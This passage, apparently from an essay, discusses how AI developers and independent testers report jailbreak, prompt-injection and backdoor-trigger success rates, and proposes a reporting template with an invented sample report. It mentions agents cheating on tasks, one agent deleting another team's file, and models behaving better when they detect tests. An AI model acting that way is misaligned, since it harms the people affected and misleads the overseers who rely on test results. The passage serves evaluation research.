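A worst-case analyst would reject the figure of one in a thousand because it applies to a model drawn at random from a repository. If a supplier has singled out this buyer, the prior odds could be far higher. The buyer can't resolve this objection statistically and has to find out where the model came from, or use one whose training someone can verify.

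### What developers publish

Most published results leave out some of the numbers these decisions require. In a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the newest from May 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. It was apparently in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts led to a response rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. This implies a failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Users receive single responses, so the missing figure matters more for deployment.

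Newer documents differ in how many attempts their tests allow. VentureBeat compared prompt-injection tests in June 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

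OpenAI has since published more detail. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the company's automated attacker succeeded on about 0.05% of direct attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks hidden in tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. OpenAI was right to report the two kinds of attack separately. But each figure is still an average, and 3.77% could come from many weak attacks or from a few that nearly always work.

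When no attack succeeds, evaluators often report a rate of 0%. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were independent draws from one source, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable. How reassuring that is depends on how many people looked, for how long, and how often they would have succeeded against a weaker model.

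Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues for several claims separately instead of giving one overall score. Among them are that the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misbehavior is low, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misbehavior is low. The first claim roughly covers hidden behaviors that nobody planted, and the second roughly covers backdoors. Separate arguments suit risks that behavioral tests can't bound, but a reader can't put "low" into the cost threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the latest system card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He complains that the company's risk assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes", but adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

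Another result in the 5.2 card affects how far to trust the others. An automated audit looked inside the model for signs that it had recognized a test and that this had influenced what it did. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and 43% scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. That percentage doesn't show how high the worst transcripts scored. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that a more important gap is that the card barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, every attack success rate measured in a test is too low, and the model's belief that it isn't being tested works as a trigger for worse behavior.

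### What independent testers publish

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026, uses a different headline measure for each kind of test. For help with chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that a jailbreak works in a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are useful for comparing models, but people seeking such help can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts would work is about half. Real attempts are correlated, so the chance is probably lower, but the single-attempt rate isn't enough to tell how much lower.

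For cheating on ordinary tasks, the tracker reports the mean over 25 scenarios, which was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. No attacker picks the scenario, so an average is a reasonable choice. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%, and whether that matters depends on the scenario. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up disk space and deleted a large file another team was using, a failure that a backup would make recoverable.

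In Gray Swan's public competitions, the success rate depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or participants. The tracker lists 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, while 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent 200 would have succeeded at least once. Some participants surely sent only a few, but the low share who succeeded still suggests that skill matters a great deal and that the 2.8% average doesn't describe the success rate of either beginners or experts.

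Counts also let readers do their own calculations. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose coauthors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, analyzed a competition in which an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Gray Swan reports 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts by 464 people, across 13 models and 41 scenarios. From these counts, readers can calculate that about 3.2% of attempts succeeded and see that all the attempts came from a few hundred independent attackers.

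### What a full report should contain

After reviewing 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, called for better probabilistic metrics and for a clear account of what each benchmark can't measure. Kaur offers a template for reporting clean results that does much of this. It asks for:

- the kind of harm, the method of attack and what counts as one trial
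- the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, and the correlation between related prompts
- an upper bound on the failure rate, with and without an adjustment for that correlation
- K, O and the likelihood ratio that the test achieved
- how often the attack succeeds on a model known to be dangerous and on an acceptable one
- the success rate on attack families held out of the defense's development
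- the strongest claim that the result supports

If the failure may be too rare for any practical test to detect, the developer has to state this and name the other evidence. Most of these entries take no extra work because the developer already has the numbers. The success rate on an acceptable model is the hardest to fill in, and Kaur allows a bound instead. The template has no entries for tail scores or the worst family because a clean result makes them all zero, but a report on defenses that sometimes fail needs them.

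### A sample report for defenses A and B

The report below is invented. The evaluator sorted the twenty triggers into four families of five and made 100 attempts with each trigger, taking one response per attempt. Without a defense, all 2,000 attempts succeeded. The upper bounds apply to new attempts with the same triggers. For each defense, the four bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

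| Family (500 attempts each) | Successes, A | Rate and upper bound, A | Successes, B | Rate and upper bound, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 25 | 5.0%, up to 7.6% | 0 | 0%, up to 0.9% |
| Phrases | 26 | 5.2%, up to 7.9% | 0 | 0%, up to 0.9% |
| Dates | 22 | 4.4%, up to 6.9% | 0 | 0%, up to 0.9% |
| Code strings | 27 | 5.4%, up to 8.1% | 100 | 20.0%, up to 24.3% |

The evaluator then retested each defense's two worst triggers with 100 new attempts each, to correct for luck in the first round.

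| Score | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR (95% interval) | 5.0% (4.1% to 6.0%) | 5.0% (4.1% to 6.0%) |
| Worst-family rate | 5.4% | 20.0% |
| Worst trigger, first test | 9 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Same trigger, retest | 5 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| CVaR over triggers, worst 10%, first test | 8.5% | 50% |
| Same triggers, retest | 5.5% | 50% |
| Success within ten tries on one random trigger, if tries are independent | 40% | 5% |

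**Attempt budget.** 2,200 attempts per defense, with fixed triggers. The evaluator did not adapt the attacks to either defense.

To check the judge's scores, two people read every response marked as a success and a random 300 of those marked as failures. They found no errors, but up to 1% of the recorded failures could still be successes.

The evaluators did not test writing styles, sentence structures, triggers that need two conditions at once, triggers spread over several turns of conversation, or retraining of the defended model. Nobody inspected the weights.

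The results for A support the claim that a single attempt with any of these triggers now succeeds about 5% of the time. The defense does not stop an attacker who can try many times.

The results for B support the claim that the defense blocks triggers 1 to 19 but not trigger 20. In the main test, none of the 1,900 attempts with triggers 1 to 19 succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.16% on the success rate for the nineteen together.

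**Claims not supported for either.** That other triggers would fail, or that the hidden behaviors are gone from the model.

The breakdown also shows B's developer what to fix. If B is a filter, adding trigger 20 to its list could bring the count to 0 in 2,000 attempts. But that result would be compatible with up to 53% of all families getting through, even if the evaluator had drawn the four families at random from all those that exist and testing always exposed a surviving family.
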